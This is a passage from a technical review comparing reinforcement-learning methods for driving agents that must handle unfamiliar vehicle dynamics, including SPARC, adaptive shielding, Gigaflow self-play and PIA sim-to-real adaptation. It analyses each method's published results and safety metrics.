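As suggested earlier, the likely cause is input values that were absent from training, and the choice of test cars makes the problem worse. The isolation forest scores cars on the kind of features that the Oracle receives as input, so it holds out the cars whose descriptions are least like those in training. For example, if the lightest training car weighs 800 kg and the network has learned to brake 1 m later for every 50 kg less, it might brake 13 m later in a 150 kg kart. Training would not have corrected this rule if it was wrong for cars that light.

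SPARC receives the kart's recent motion instead. A kart's mass and length may be far outside the training set while its rate of turn and braking are within the range of the lighter sports cars. In that case, the history adapter gets a more familiar input than the Oracle. SPARC would lose this advantage with cars that also move in unfamiliar ways, and it did fail with 11% of the unseen cars on the Nürburgring.

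Grooten and colleagues offer a different explanation for another test in which SPARC also did slightly better than the Oracle. They suggest that the Oracle is at a disadvantage because it has no history, and recent driving may reveal things that the current observation doesn't. Lack of history can't be the main reason the Oracle failed with held-out cars on Grand Valley and the rallycross track, because the observation-only agent had no history either and finished with more of those cars.

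### Varying power and mass

That other test, described earlier, varies the engine power and mass of a single racing car. Each method was trained three times and tested after each training on 320 settings outside the training range, for a total of 960 attempts per method.

| Method | Unfinished, out of 960 | Average lap-time ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 1 | 0.991 ± 0.001 |
| Oracle | 7 | 0.996 ± 0.007 |
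| RMA | 8 | 1.000 ± 0.003 |
| Current observation only | 12 | 1.013 ± 0.014 |
| Observation and history | 16 | 1.014 ± 0.001 |

SPARC did best on both measures, and its only failure was at an extreme setting. RMA had the most trouble with light cars with powerful engines. Inside the training range, SPARC, RMA and the Oracle finished every lap at nearly the same speed, so the differences appear only with unfamiliar cars.

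However, the observation-only agent's published average of 98.75% and standard error of 1.25 are possible only if one of its three training runs produced all 12 failures. The agents from the other two runs therefore finished every setting, which is better than SPARC's average, without any information about the car. An operator who picked one of those two would have seen no sign that this kind of agent can fail.

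### After the game's physics changed

The game's physics update mentioned earlier came in March 2025. The table shows the share of cars that finished on Grand Valley before and after it. The agents were trained only on the old version.

| Method | Familiar cars | Unseen cars |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 100% → 89.1% | 93.2% → 74.8% |
| Observation and history | 99.3% → 89.3% | 94.2% → 72.8% |
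| RMA | 99.3% → 95.1% | 95.1% → 81.6% |
| SPARC | 100% → 98.3% | 98.1% → 97.1% |
| Oracle | 100% → 99.8% | 93.2% → 91.3% |

This is SPARC's most impressive result. SPARC failed with one more unseen car than before, while the observation-only agent failed with 19 more. SPARC's average lap-time ratio in these cars rose only from 1.045 to 1.074. The paper gives no error estimates for this test, and every percentage matches a whole number of cars, which suggests one trained agent per method. Training each method again could give quite different results, as the power-and-mass test shows.

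The reason for SPARC's success is also not fully clear. Grooten and colleagues credit its ability to infer an unknown context. But the Oracle lost only two unseen cars, even though it had no history and its description of the cars didn't cover the update. The agent with plain history lost 22, even though it had the same record of recent driving as SPARC. So having a history was neither necessary nor sufficient for holding up after the update. The three methods that used the true context in training all held up better than the two that didn't, so the benefit may come from learning how driving should differ between cars. An agent that never receives the context has to compromise more between them.

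### Unfinished laps and safety

An unfinished lap could mean that the agent crashed at full speed, spun, or got the car stuck on the grass. The published results don't distinguish between these causes.

Finishing a lap is also a limited measure of safety. An agent can run wide or scrape a barrier and still finish, and the paper doesn't report counts of either. The agents are trained to be fast, so they have good reason to drive close to the limit of grip. On a public road, a driver who used the full width of the road at every bend would be dangerous even if they completed every trip.

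The completion rate also depends on lap length. If SPARC failed equally often per kilometre on both tracks, its 98.06% completion rate on Grand Valley's 5.1 km lap would become 90.7% over the Nürburgring's 25.4 km, close to the measured 89.0%. This is only a rough check, because some cars are much harder to drive than others, but it suggests that SPARC's completion rate is lower on the Nürburgring largely because the lap is longer. The results are good evidence that one set of weights can control many unfamiliar cars, but we can't infer much from them about how often it would hurt someone.

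### Filtering actions through an inferred model

Some studies of hidden changes in dynamics measure safety directly, although mostly on tasks other than driving. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, add a *shield*, a program that checks the policy's actions before the robot carries them out. In their main tests, two simulated robots called Point and Car move among obstacles, push objects, press buttons or circle inside a boundary, but Car does not drive on roads.

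The shield needs to predict where each action would take the robot. Its model combines several functions $g_i$, learned beforehand from 1,000 recorded episodes, with weights $b_i$:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t)$$

During an episode, the program fits the $b_i$ to the robot's recent movements. Only these few numbers change, so the method can adjust to a heavy or slippery robot without retraining its networks. The policy also receives the $b_i$ as input, much as SPARC's policy receives its encoding of the history.

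At each step, the shield checks the distance to the nearest obstacle and leaves the policy's action unchanged if that distance is large. Otherwise, it samples several actions from the policy, predicts the result of each, and subtracts a margin for error from the predicted clearance. The margin comes from *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to set a bound that new errors should rarely exceed. With 100 recorded errors and a target failure rate of 2%, the basic version of the method uses the 99th smallest error as the bound.

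The shield subtracts this error twice, because its predictions for both the robot and the obstacle may be wrong. If the error is 3 cm, an action with a predicted clearance 4 cm beyond the required distance scores −2 cm, and one with 9 cm scores +3 cm. The shield picks at random among the best actions with positive scores. If no action has a positive score, it takes the one with the highest score.

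Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the long-run share of unsafe steps:

$$\text{unsafe share} \le \delta + \bar{\epsilon}(1 - \delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the rate at which predictions exceed the margin, and $\bar{\epsilon}$ is the share of steps at which no action passes the check. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $\bar{\epsilon} = 0.05$, the bound is 6.9%. Even with $\bar{\epsilon} = 0$, it allows one unsafe step in 50, or one every five seconds at ten steps per second. A car approaching a bend too fast may have no safe action left, and the shield can do little about this because it typically plans only one or two steps ahead.

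The shield also records errors for the first 100 steps of each episode without applying the margin. The robot therefore has less protection at the start, when a new vehicle is least familiar. An operator could instead start with a large fixed margin and reduce it as data comes in.

In training, the experimenters scaled gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by factors between 0.3 and 1.7. In testing, they used factors of 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 and added more obstacles. They combined the shield with a training method that steers the policy away from actions with high long-term costs. In the plots, this combination generally kept violations low without giving up much reward, while two of the rival methods were safe mainly by giving up reward.

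The paper's exact violation rates come from supplementary experiments and are less consistent. The next table shows the share of unsafe steps at the end of training, with the same hidden parameters varying over the training range. The baseline is PPO-Lagrangian, a standard safe-learning algorithm, which receives the true parameters. The combined method has to infer them and samples 20 candidate actions.

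| Task (none involves road driving) | Baseline | With shield and safer training |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circling | 13.38 ± 6.74% | 2.03 ± 0.87% |
| Car robot, circling | 2.57 ± 0.23% | 0.93 ± 0.09% |
| Point robot, reaching a goal | 3.35 ± 0.20% | 2.75 ± 0.32% |
| Car robot, reaching a goal | 3.36 ± 0.46% | 3.43 ± 0.83% |

The method helped greatly when the robots circled but not when the Car robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, which is probably the closest of these tasks to driving. Sampling more actions didn't reliably help. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to prediction errors, which can make a dangerous action look safe. Because a shield depends on its model of the vehicle, an unfamiliar vehicle weakens the shield as well as the policy.

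### Five methods in one car-following test

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, include a driving task in which the agent controls the throttle and brakes of the third car in a line. The first car follows recorded speed profiles, and the others follow a standard model of human driving. Both training and deployment are simulated, with different physical parameters in deployment.

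The experiment compares five ways to train the agent:

- Nominal training uses a single standard set of physical parameters.
- Domain randomization draws the parameters at random for each training environment.
- Robust training exposes the agent to the most harmful errors in its observations.
- SPiDR, which As and colleagues published in 2025, adds a pessimistic estimate of the cost during training, so that the agent leaves a margin for differences between training and deployment.
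- Han and Feng's own method infers the context from recent driving and adjusts its caution to how much data it has.

The method learns a distribution of possible costs for each action instead of a single average. The agent judges an action by the worst part of this distribution, and a higher setting of $\eta$ makes that part smaller and more extreme. Suppose ten equally likely outcomes have costs of 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 17 and 30. Their average is 10, which would satisfy a limit of 20. With $\eta = 0.8$, only the worst 20% of outcomes count, and the average of those two is 23.5, which breaks the limit. The agent would then adjust the action to lower its cost. $\eta$ starts high, when the agent has little evidence about the vehicle, and falls as evidence accumulates. SPARC has no such mechanism, so nothing makes it drive more gently while its history is empty.

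The cost in the driving task is the inverse of the time to collision. If the agent is 20 m behind another car and closing at 2 m/s, it has 10 seconds until impact, and the cost at that step is 0.1. The same calculation applies to the car behind, and the cost is the larger of the two values. Crashes are not counted, so a method with a lower cost kept safer gaps but didn't necessarily have fewer collisions.

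Some of the deployed cars had much weaker brakes than any in training. Brake force ranged from 50% to 100% of the standard value in training and from 20% to 50% in deployment. Mass could also be up to 20% above standard in deployment, compared with 10% in training. With Han and Feng's standard brake force of 18,000 N and mass of 1,000 kg, the heaviest car with the weakest brakes can slow down at 8.2 m/s² in training and 3.0 m/s² in deployment. Ignoring air resistance, stopping from 20 m/s would take 24 m in the training car and 67 m in the deployed one.

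| Method | Driving: cost (limit 20) | Driving: reward | Not driving: cost (limit 10) | Not driving: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 31.0 ± 4.0 | 284 ± 276 | 29.6 ± 3.7 | 91 ± 7 |
| Domain randomization | 21.6 ± 4.5 | 405 ± 176 | 35.9 ± 5.5 | 83 ± 11 |
| Robust training | 27.8 ± 4.0 | 366 ± 181 | 24.1 ± 2.6 | 13 ± 9 |
| SPiDR | 18.5 ± 4.2 | 280 ± 200 | 11.2 ± 1.7 | 43 ± 4 |
| Han and Feng | 16.8 ± 3.3 | 365 ± 161 | 8.9 ± 0.9 | 50 ± 9 |

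In the non-driving task, PointGoal2 from Safety Gym, a simple robot crosses a cluttered space. Han and Feng's method is the only one whose average cost stays within the limit in both tasks. In the driving task, SPiDR also meets the limit on average, and domain randomization slightly exceeds it but gets the highest reward. However, the spreads are wide. If the figures after ± are standard deviations and the results follow a bell curve, about one run in six with Han and Feng's method would exceed the limit.

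Compared with nominal training, domain randomization reduced the cost by nearly a third in the driving task but increased it by a fifth in PointGoal2. A method's results with a robot in a cluttered room are therefore a poor guide to how it will perform in a car, and this applies to the shielding results too. Robust training did poorly because it prepared the agent for errors in its observations, while the test changed the vehicle.

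Han and Feng also prove a safety guarantee, but it assumes that the deployed environment falls within the range of environments used for training. The brakes in their driving test fall outside that range, so the proof doesn't cover the low cost measured there, although that result is encouraging.

The PointGoal2 tests also measured how much the adjustable caution contributed. Without it, the agent inferred the context in the same way but had an average cost of 10.1, just over the limit. Most of the excess came early, before the agent had gathered much evidence about its environment. With the adjustment, the average cost fell to 8.9 and the reward fell from 54 to 50.

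SPiDR's agent sometimes avoided costs in PointGoal2 by stopping completely. Stopping lowers both the cost and the reward, as with the parked car in the earlier example. A robot rarely incurs costs by standing still among obstacles in a room, but a car that stops in traffic does. If the car in the driving task stopped 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s, the time to collision would be two seconds and the cost would be 0.5 per step. That is five times the agent's cost when it closes on the car ahead at 2 m/s.

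## Training on random vehicles at large scale

Grooten and colleagues trained their racing agents on about 400 cars, and a game's catalogue limits how many are available. A simulator that represents a car as a rectangle and a few coefficients can generate a new vehicle for every driver in every episode. With this method, called domain randomization, the range of training vehicles can be wide enough to include most vehicles the policy will later control. The largest experiments of this kind use self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars.

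### Copies of one driver

Each copy of the policy receives its own view of the road and chooses its own actions, and the experience of all the copies trains the same network. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), one policy controls up to 64 vehicles in a scene. Because the other drivers are also copies, nobody has to program or record them, and they become more competent as the policy improves. The copies have a reason to cooperate because both cars lose in a collision, whereas many of the famous successes of self-play came in games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

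*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple that makes traffic less predictable by giving each driver its own vehicle and reward weights. Every driver earns 1 point for reaching a waypoint and loses $\alpha + 0.1v$ points for a collision at speed $v$, in metres per second. The simulator draws $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 for each driver. In a collision at 10 m/s, the most reckless driver loses 1 point, the same amount it earns for a waypoint, and the most careful driver loses 4. Other random weights cover red lights, comfort and position in the lane. Each driver has access only to its own weights, so it has to allow for cars that run red lights or occasionally drive against the traffic. Up to 5% of drivers also fail to detect other vehicles at times, and up to 10% brake suddenly for no reason.

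Variety among the drivers seems to matter as well as the amount of training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested policies trained by self-play for 100 billion agent steps, both among copies of themselves and among cars that followed a standard car-following formula. Longer training did not close the gap in at-fault collisions between the two kinds of traffic. The paper credits Gigaflow's random reward weights with solving this problem. This result concerns unfamiliar drivers, so it is only weak evidence about unfamiliar vehicles.

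Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once on eight graphics processors, and each world has up to 150 road users. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million km, the run costs under $8,000. The simulator stretches, skews and mirrors eight maps with 136 km of lanes into 128 variants.

### What varies from one vehicle to the next

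For each driver in each episode, Gigaflow draws a length between 0.8 and 7 m and a width between 0.8 and 3 m, and caps the width at the length. The smallest vehicles have the footprint of a pedestrian. Because the simulator draws length and width independently, only about 15% of its vehicles are roughly the size of a passenger car (3.5–5.5 m long and 1.5–2.5 m wide). If all vehicles drove equally far, these car-sized vehicles would still have driven about 235 million km.

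The policy controls a vehicle by commanding jerk. After a time step $\Delta t$, the sideways acceleration is

$$a_{\text{lat}}^{(t)} = a_{\text{lat}}^{(t-1)} + C_{\text{steer}}\, j_{\text{lat}}\, \Delta t$$

where $j_{\text{lat}}$ is −4, 0 or 4 m/s³. The coefficient $C_{\text{steer}}$ lies between 0.8 and 1.25, with half the draws below 1 and half above. Under the strongest command, the least responsive vehicle takes 0.94 s to build up 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration and the most responsive takes 0.60 s. At 10 m/s, they cover 9.4 m and 6.0 m of road in that time. A second coefficient with the same range scales the response to throttle and brake commands. Two more set the maximum forward acceleration, between 1.7 and 3.75 m/s², and the top speed, between 13 and 30 m/s.

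The policy receives the car's dimensions and response coefficients as inputs, like the Oracle in the racing experiments. It has no memory of earlier steps, so unlike SPARC, it could not infer a hidden coefficient from the car's recent behaviour.

Length affects motion less in Gigaflow than in the earlier example, where two cars with different wheelbases held the same steering angle. Gigaflow's policy commands a change in sideways acceleration, and the simulator works out the steering angle each vehicle needs, so the policy doesn't have to learn to compensate for wheelbase in ordinary bends. Sideways acceleration cannot exceed 4 m/s², so the tightest possible curve at 10 m/s has a radius of 25 m. Because the wheelbase is 60% of the length, this curve takes about 6 degrees of steering in a 4.5 m car and 10 degrees in a 7 m vehicle. Both angles are within the 31.5-degree steering limit, so both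 vehicles follow the same curve under the same command. Wheelbase matters only when the steering reaches that limit or cannot turn fast enough, which happens mainly in slow, tight turns.

Gigaflow does not vary braking strength. Every vehicle can slow down at up to 5 m/s², so each needs at least 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. The weakest brakes in Han and Feng's test required 67 m. Gigaflow also has no variable for mass or tyre grip, so even 1.6 billion km of driving in it does not expose a policy to the effects of an overloaded vehicle or a wet road.

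### Why later authors call the dynamics homogeneous

All vehicles in Gigaflow share one set of equations, but the coefficients in those equations differ from vehicle to vehicle. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes Gigaflow as having "homogeneous agent dynamics". The phrase means that one bicycle model moves every class of road user and that a truck is just a larger box, so it is compatible with the random coefficients. *SHRED* (2026) similarly describes Gigaflow's agents as sharing the same equations, with most of their diversity coming from the variables that the policy receives.

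Random coefficients prepare a policy only for vehicles that the shared equations can describe. In Gigaflow, no choice of coefficients makes a truck's tyres slip or its trailer swing outwards. At test time, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues represent vehicles longer than 7 m as several smaller boxes, such as one for a truck's tractor and another for its trailer. *TerraZero*, a simulator from Applied Intuition, instead has separate models for different classes of road user. Its trucks follow a bicycle model with added cornering forces from the tyres, while its pedestrians follow a unicycle model.

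### New roads and new traffic

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on three benchmarks without further training.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan, based on recorded city driving | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax, based on recorded driving | 99.16 | 94.3 |

Each earlier method had been trained or designed for its particular benchmark, so beating all of them with one policy is impressive. The CARLA result is a weaker test of driving on new roads than the others, because Gigaflow's training maps are variants of CARLA maps. The Waymax score uses a formula that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised. They also reviewed the policy's 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, another car swerved into the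 policy's car or the scenario began with a collision already in progress.

These benchmarks change the roads, the other drivers and the definition of good driving. The published scores aren't broken down by the controlled vehicle's size or response, and the account of the CARLA test omits how the policy's commands became throttle and steering, so it is unclear how much unfamiliar physics the policy had to handle.

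### Seventeen and a half years between incidents

The claim that Gigaflow's policy drives for 17.5 years between incidents comes from a separate test, in which an incident was any collision or departure from the road. The policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, which works out to about 20 km/h of continuous driving.

Each simulated world contained 50 drivers, all copies of the policy under test. The experimenters set every copy to drive safely, with the maximum penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. They also removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, used conventional traffic lights and let the policy make 15 decisions per second instead of about three.

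The choice of other drivers probably improved Gigaflow's figure a great deal. In the training traffic of Sisask and colleagues, a tenth of the vehicles had a collision penalty below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These vehicles would be in about a fifth of vehicle pairs, but they were involved in 49% of collisions. Replacing careless drivers with careful ones can therefore prevent many collisions without improving the policy under test. Gigaflow's figure is for traffic made up entirely of cautious copies of the policy, and a single copy among human drivers could do much worse.

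Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, and as little as 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. Gigaflow's count is stricter in one respect, since police never hear about many minor collisions. But human drivers are at a disadvantage in the comparison because they share the road with strangers and can misjudge where other cars are.

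The vehicles in this test shared a top speed of 20 m/s. They were 2 to 5.5 m long and 1.5 to 2.5 m wide, well inside the training range, so the result offers no evidence about vehicles of an unfamiliar size. The experimenters gave each driver dimensions that extended 10 cm further on each side than the actual vehicle. Since the policy takes its stated dimensions into account, overstating them should make it leave more room. This resembles the fixed safety margin missing from Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report no result without the extra 10 cm, so its contribution is unknown.

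### Hiding the car's response

Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, built on the same approach but hid the vehicle's tyre friction and its steering and acceleration gains from the policy. The policy still receives the vehicle's dimensions. The vehicles range from a bicycle to a bus. They trained on a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes because they eventually want to deploy the system there.

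Policies trained without random gains made no meaningful progress in CARLA. This is the most direct evidence from large-scale driving that randomizing a vehicle's response helps with unfamiliar dynamics. But Sisask and colleagues give no scores for the failed policies, and they discuss the two gains only together. The steering gain may account for most of the benefit, since the failed policies steered too much or too little.

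The result also shows that a policy can handle small hidden differences without identifying them. One of the two networks in the study, a Transformer, receives only the current state, so it cannot work out the gains from the car's past movements, yet it completed 67% to 84% of the average CARLA route. Presumably it corrected its steering whenever the car drifted from the intended line, which is easier with gains within 10% of normal than with the much larger changes in the racing tests.

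The friction setting has less effect than its range suggests. The policy can command at most 4 m/s² of braking, or 4.4 m/s² with the highest gain, while even the worst tyres allow 6.9 m/s². Low friction therefore never lengthens a stop on a straight road, though it can make a car run wide in a bend.

The scores in CARLA were much lower than Gigaflow's. The driving score starts from the share of the route completed and falls with each infraction. In the table, Deep Sets is the study's other network, which has a memory.

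| CARLA routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The Deep Sets policy often left the road, but the Transformer's low scores come largely from traffic violations. It collided with vehicles and pedestrians at a rate broadly similar to Gigaflow's. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of its red-light violations and found that in about 84% the light had changed after the car crossed the stop line. Their own simulator penalises a car for touching a red stop line, whereas CARLA also penalises one that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. In the other 16%, the policy avoided the training penalty by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane, which the line does not cover.

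Stop signs caused a similar problem, which a better tyre model wouldn't fix. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common there, so the reward had no penalty for failing to stop. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, the car had nobody to yield to. In 14%, it created a dangerous situation. The researchers also built 63 scenarios in which two cars approached a junction, one from behind a stop line. When they hid the line from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scenario.

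Some failures in Waymax do look physical. Of the 56 failures inspected, 13% happened because the car left too little room when passing another vehicle. Adding the collisions with road edges described earlier brings the share caused by clearance problems to 45%. The study doesn't show whether these problems were more common in long or wide vehicles.

Gigaflow's policy receives its coefficients as inputs, while the Tartu policies' parameters are hidden. This could contribute to the gap in scores, but the two projects also differ in their maps, rewards and scale. The Tartu networks are about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's. The Deep Sets policy trained on 630 years of driving and the Transformer on 57, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

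### From a simulated state to a camera

*TerraTransfer* uses a narrower range of vehicle sizes but a wider range of responses. It trains only on passenger cars, with lengths of 3.5 to 5.5 m, widths of 1.5 to 2.5 m and heights of 1.2 to 2.0 m. The coefficients for steering, throttle, maximum acceleration and top speed each vary from 0.5 to 1.5. The project adopts Gigaflow's equations, under which the least responsive car takes 1.5 s to build up 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration and the most responsive takes 0.5 s. At 10 m/s, they travel 15 m and 5 m respectively in that time. With these vehicle parameters as inputs, the policy trained for over 2.4 billion km.

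The project's title refers to transfer from a simulated description of the scene to camera images. After self-play, the researchers froze the policy and used it as a teacher, which received the positions of lanes and vehicles directly. A second network, the student, received camera images and learned to choose the same actions as the teacher. The training set contained 1.83 million images from nuPlan, each paired with a description of the scene. The researchers tested the student in HUGSim, which reconstructs realistic camera views from nuScenes, a different collection of recorded drives.

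On a scale from 0 to 1, the teacher scored 0.520 and the student 0.490, so the student kept most of the teacher's ability despite the new input and the new dataset. On the most extreme scenarios, where other vehicles may actively steer into the car, the student scored only 0.150. The teacher scored only slightly higher, at 0.185, because its route completion fell from 84% on the easy scenarios to 24% on the extreme ones. Its collision-avoidance score stayed above 0.95, but it usually avoided collisions by making little progress, like the cautious agents in earlier sections.

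This evaluation tests a change of sensor and location but does not compare different cars. Anyone who wants to use such a policy in another vehicle would have to supply the car's size and response coefficients, because the student inherits the part of the network that takes them as inputs. An engineer could measure the size with a tape measure, but would have to estimate the steering coefficient, a number from the simulator's equations, from test drives. *TerraTransfer* reports no test with a wrong estimate.

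### What the randomization has been shown to do

The table compares the vehicles in the three training programmes. The response coefficients are multiples of a standard response.

| Property | Gigaflow | Sisask and colleagues | *TerraTransfer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8–7 m | Bicycle to bus | 3.5–5.5 m |
| Width | 0.8–3 m | Bicycle to bus | 1.5–2.5 m |
| Steering and throttle response | 0.8–1.25 | 0.9–1.1, hidden | 0.5–1.5 |
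| Tyre friction | Same limits for all | 0.7–1.3, hidden | Same limits for all |

None of these studies reports removing only the randomization of vehicle size, and none reports results for a vehicle whose size is outside the training range. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran shorter experiments to measure how features of their training algorithm contributed, but scored them on the same three benchmarks, which don't separately test vehicles of unfamiliar size.

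The best evidence that Gigaflow's policy learned something from training on random sizes is a few illustrated drives in which only the vehicle's dimensions change. A slender vehicle squeezes past an obstacle, a compact one makes a U-turn, and a larger one resorts to a three-point turn. The policy uses the size it is given to choose a manoeuvre, but the illustration includes no failure rates. It also doesn't show whether the policy would choose sensibly for a vehicle 3.5 m wide, where it would have to extrapolate, as the Oracle did with unusual racing cars.

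A direct test would be to train one group of policies on vehicle widths up to 2.5 m and another on a single fixed width, with all other settings the same, and then count collisions in both groups at widths from 2.5 to 3 m. The shorter Gigaflow experiments used about a third of the computing time of the full run, so a training run of that length should cost less than $3,000 at the reported rates. Ten runs per group, enough for the reliable intervals described earlier, would cost less than $60,000 in total.

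## Trials that reach physical vehicles

Gigaflow's policy drove only simulated cars. A physical car has properties that a simulator's equations leave out, such as steering delays or tyres that grip differently as they warm up. The difference between a system's behaviour in a simulator and on a physical vehicle is called the *sim-to-real gap*. Because of this gap, moving an agent from a simulator to a physical car is a change of vehicle even if the simulator imitates that particular car. The agent can adapt by learning from drives in the physical car, or engineers can leave its weights fixed and add a controller that makes the physical car follow the simulated one.

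### Pretraining on two simulators

Remonda and colleagues let the agent learn from the physical car. Their method, Prior-Informed Adaptation (PIA), plans with a *world model*, a dynamics model that also predicts rewards. An ensemble of networks estimates the *value* of a situation, which is the total discounted reward expected from then on. The planner can therefore plan only a short way ahead and use the value estimate for everything beyond.

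The world model first trains on recordings from two simulators. One needs little compute and uses a bicycle model with tyre forces, aerodynamic loads and a drivetrain. The other is the detailed racing game Assetto Corsa. Each recording is labelled with its source and track, so the model can learn that the same command has different effects in each simulator. Zhang and colleagues' networks had no such label and had to treat differences between cars as uncertainty.

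PIA then drives in the target environment and updates its weights after each episode. At first, nearly all the training data come from the old recordings, but the share from new drives rises steadily to half by the end of adaptation. That share was much smaller in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

While the new data are still scarce, the value estimates may reflect the simulators more than the car. The planner therefore penalises plans on which the ensemble disagrees. It scores a plan of $H$ steps by

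$$G = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h\left(\hat{r}_h - \lambda u_h\right) + \gamma^H\left(\bar{Q}_H - \lambda u_H\right)$$

where $\hat{r}_h$ is the predicted reward at step $h$, $\bar{Q}_H$ is the average value estimate at the end of the plan, $u_h$ is the standard deviation of the value estimates at step $h$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose two plans differ only in their final values. Three networks estimate 60, 100 and 140 for braking late, and 85, 90 and 95 for braking early. The averages are 100 and 90, so a planner without the penalty brakes late. The standard deviations are 33 and 4, so with $\lambda = 1$ the scores become 67 and 86, and the car brakes early. If late braking works in later drives, the estimates should converge and the penalty should shrink. Unlike the crash penalty in CARL, this method doesn't need anyone to label unsafe states, but both fail when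 all the networks make the same mistake.

In an ablation, which removes one part of a method to measure its effect, the agent without the penalty failed 20 times instead of 9. It drove 8.3 miles per failure instead of 37.6, and its best lap was 1.4 seconds slower. Caution during adaptation therefore did not make the agent slower in this test.

### New tracks and less grip

Before trying a physical car, Remonda and colleagues tested PIA in Assetto Corsa on three tracks absent from the game's training recordings. One version of PIA trained only on those recordings, which came from six other tracks. The second version also trained on recordings of the three test tracks from the simpler simulator, so its training covered their layouts but not the game's detailed physics on them.

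The main method compared with PIA is FOWM, an earlier method that also adapts a world model and penalises uncertainty. FOWM used the same recordings and number of updates as the first version of PIA, but an older kind of world model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one component. SAC, a standard model-free algorithm, started from scratch. The results in the tables are averages over three training runs. At Silverstone, the experimenters also tested a surface with varying grip and one with low grip.

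| Best lap time, in seconds | SAC | FOWM | PIA, detailed simulator | PIA, both simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis (oval) | 60.00 | 60.19 | 59.97 | 60.00 |
| Red Bull Ring | 255.64 | 87.83 | 85.85 | 84.34 |
| Silverstone | Fail | 118.88 | 114.16 | 112.17 |
| Silverstone, varying grip | Fail | 122.82 | 114.94 | 112.81 |
| Silverstone, low grip | Fail | 125.85 | 119.79 | 117.61 |

| Miles per failure | SAC | FOWM | PIA, detailed simulator | PIA, both simulators |
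|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis (oval) | 80.7 | 714.7 | 1,194.3 | 1,233.3 |
| Red Bull Ring | 0.4 | 39.1 | 26.4 | 34.5 |
| Silverstone | 0.3 | 32.1 | 34.6 | 68.8 |
| Silverstone, varying grip | 0.02 | 19.5 | 42.7 | 46.6 |
| Silverstone, low grip | 0.02 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 25.6 |

The oval is so easy that even SAC matched the best lap time there without any earlier training. It also accounts for nearly nine tenths of the average distance per failure for FOWM and both versions of PIA. With the oval included, FOWM averages about 160 miles per failure and the version of PIA trained on the detailed simulator averages about 260. Without the oval, they average 26.8 and 30.0 miles, so most of that version's apparent safety advantage disappears. The version trained on both simulators still leads clearly, at 43.9 miles.

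FOWM was the safest method on the Red Bull Ring, where it drove 13% farther per failure than the better version of PIA. But that version's best lap was 3.5 seconds faster than FOWM's, so a racing team might still prefer it.

Low grip at Silverstone slowed PIA with both simulators by 5.4 seconds per lap and reduced its distance per failure by 63%. It remained faster and safer than FOWM, even though the simpler simulator's recordings all used the standard vehicle parameters. The effect of varying grip is harder to judge, because the version without the simpler simulator went farther per failure on that surface than on the normal one, and a less predictable surface should not make driving safer. With three training runs, this result is probably due to chance, so differences of a few miles elsewhere in the table may be too.

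### What the cheap simulator contributed

Remonda and colleagues also tested which part of the pretraining recordings helped at Silverstone. They hid either the track layout or the car's motion from the world model during pretraining.

| Information used from the cheap simulator | Best lap | Failures | Miles per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114.16 s | 18 | 34.6 |
| Track layout only | 113.39 s | 14 | 49.7 |
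| Vehicle motion only | 114.43 s | 27 | 17.5 |
| Both | 112.17 s | 11 | 68.8 |

The simplified vehicle motion made results worse on its own and helped only when combined with the layout. Much of PIA's improvement therefore came from information about where the road went, rather than from handling an unfamiliar car. Without the source labels, failures rose from 11 to 29, probably because the model blended the physics of the two simulators.

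Adding 1 million steps from Assetto Corsa, a detailed simulator, to 39 million steps of less detailed simulation brought the first success forward from the 36th episode to the sixth. It also cut failures from 46 to 19, about as many as with 36 million detailed steps alone.

In a separate test, the experimenters randomized tyre grip, mass, engine torque and rotational inertia in the less detailed simulator, a technique called domain randomization. When the agent also had detailed recordings of one other track, randomization raised the distance per failure from 11.3 to 13.3 miles without changing the best lap time. When it had only the less detailed recordings, randomization did not help. The benefit is small, but this is one of the few experiments to compare otherwise similar driving agents with and without randomized vehicle physics.

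### Forty-four minutes in a full-size race car

The same team then adapted PIA to a full-size autonomous race car on an oval track. They first recorded 11 minutes of the car performing set manoeuvres, such as full-throttle acceleration and circles at different speeds. Four stages of eight episodes followed. PIA kept learning during each stage, and the data it gathered went into the pretraining for the next.

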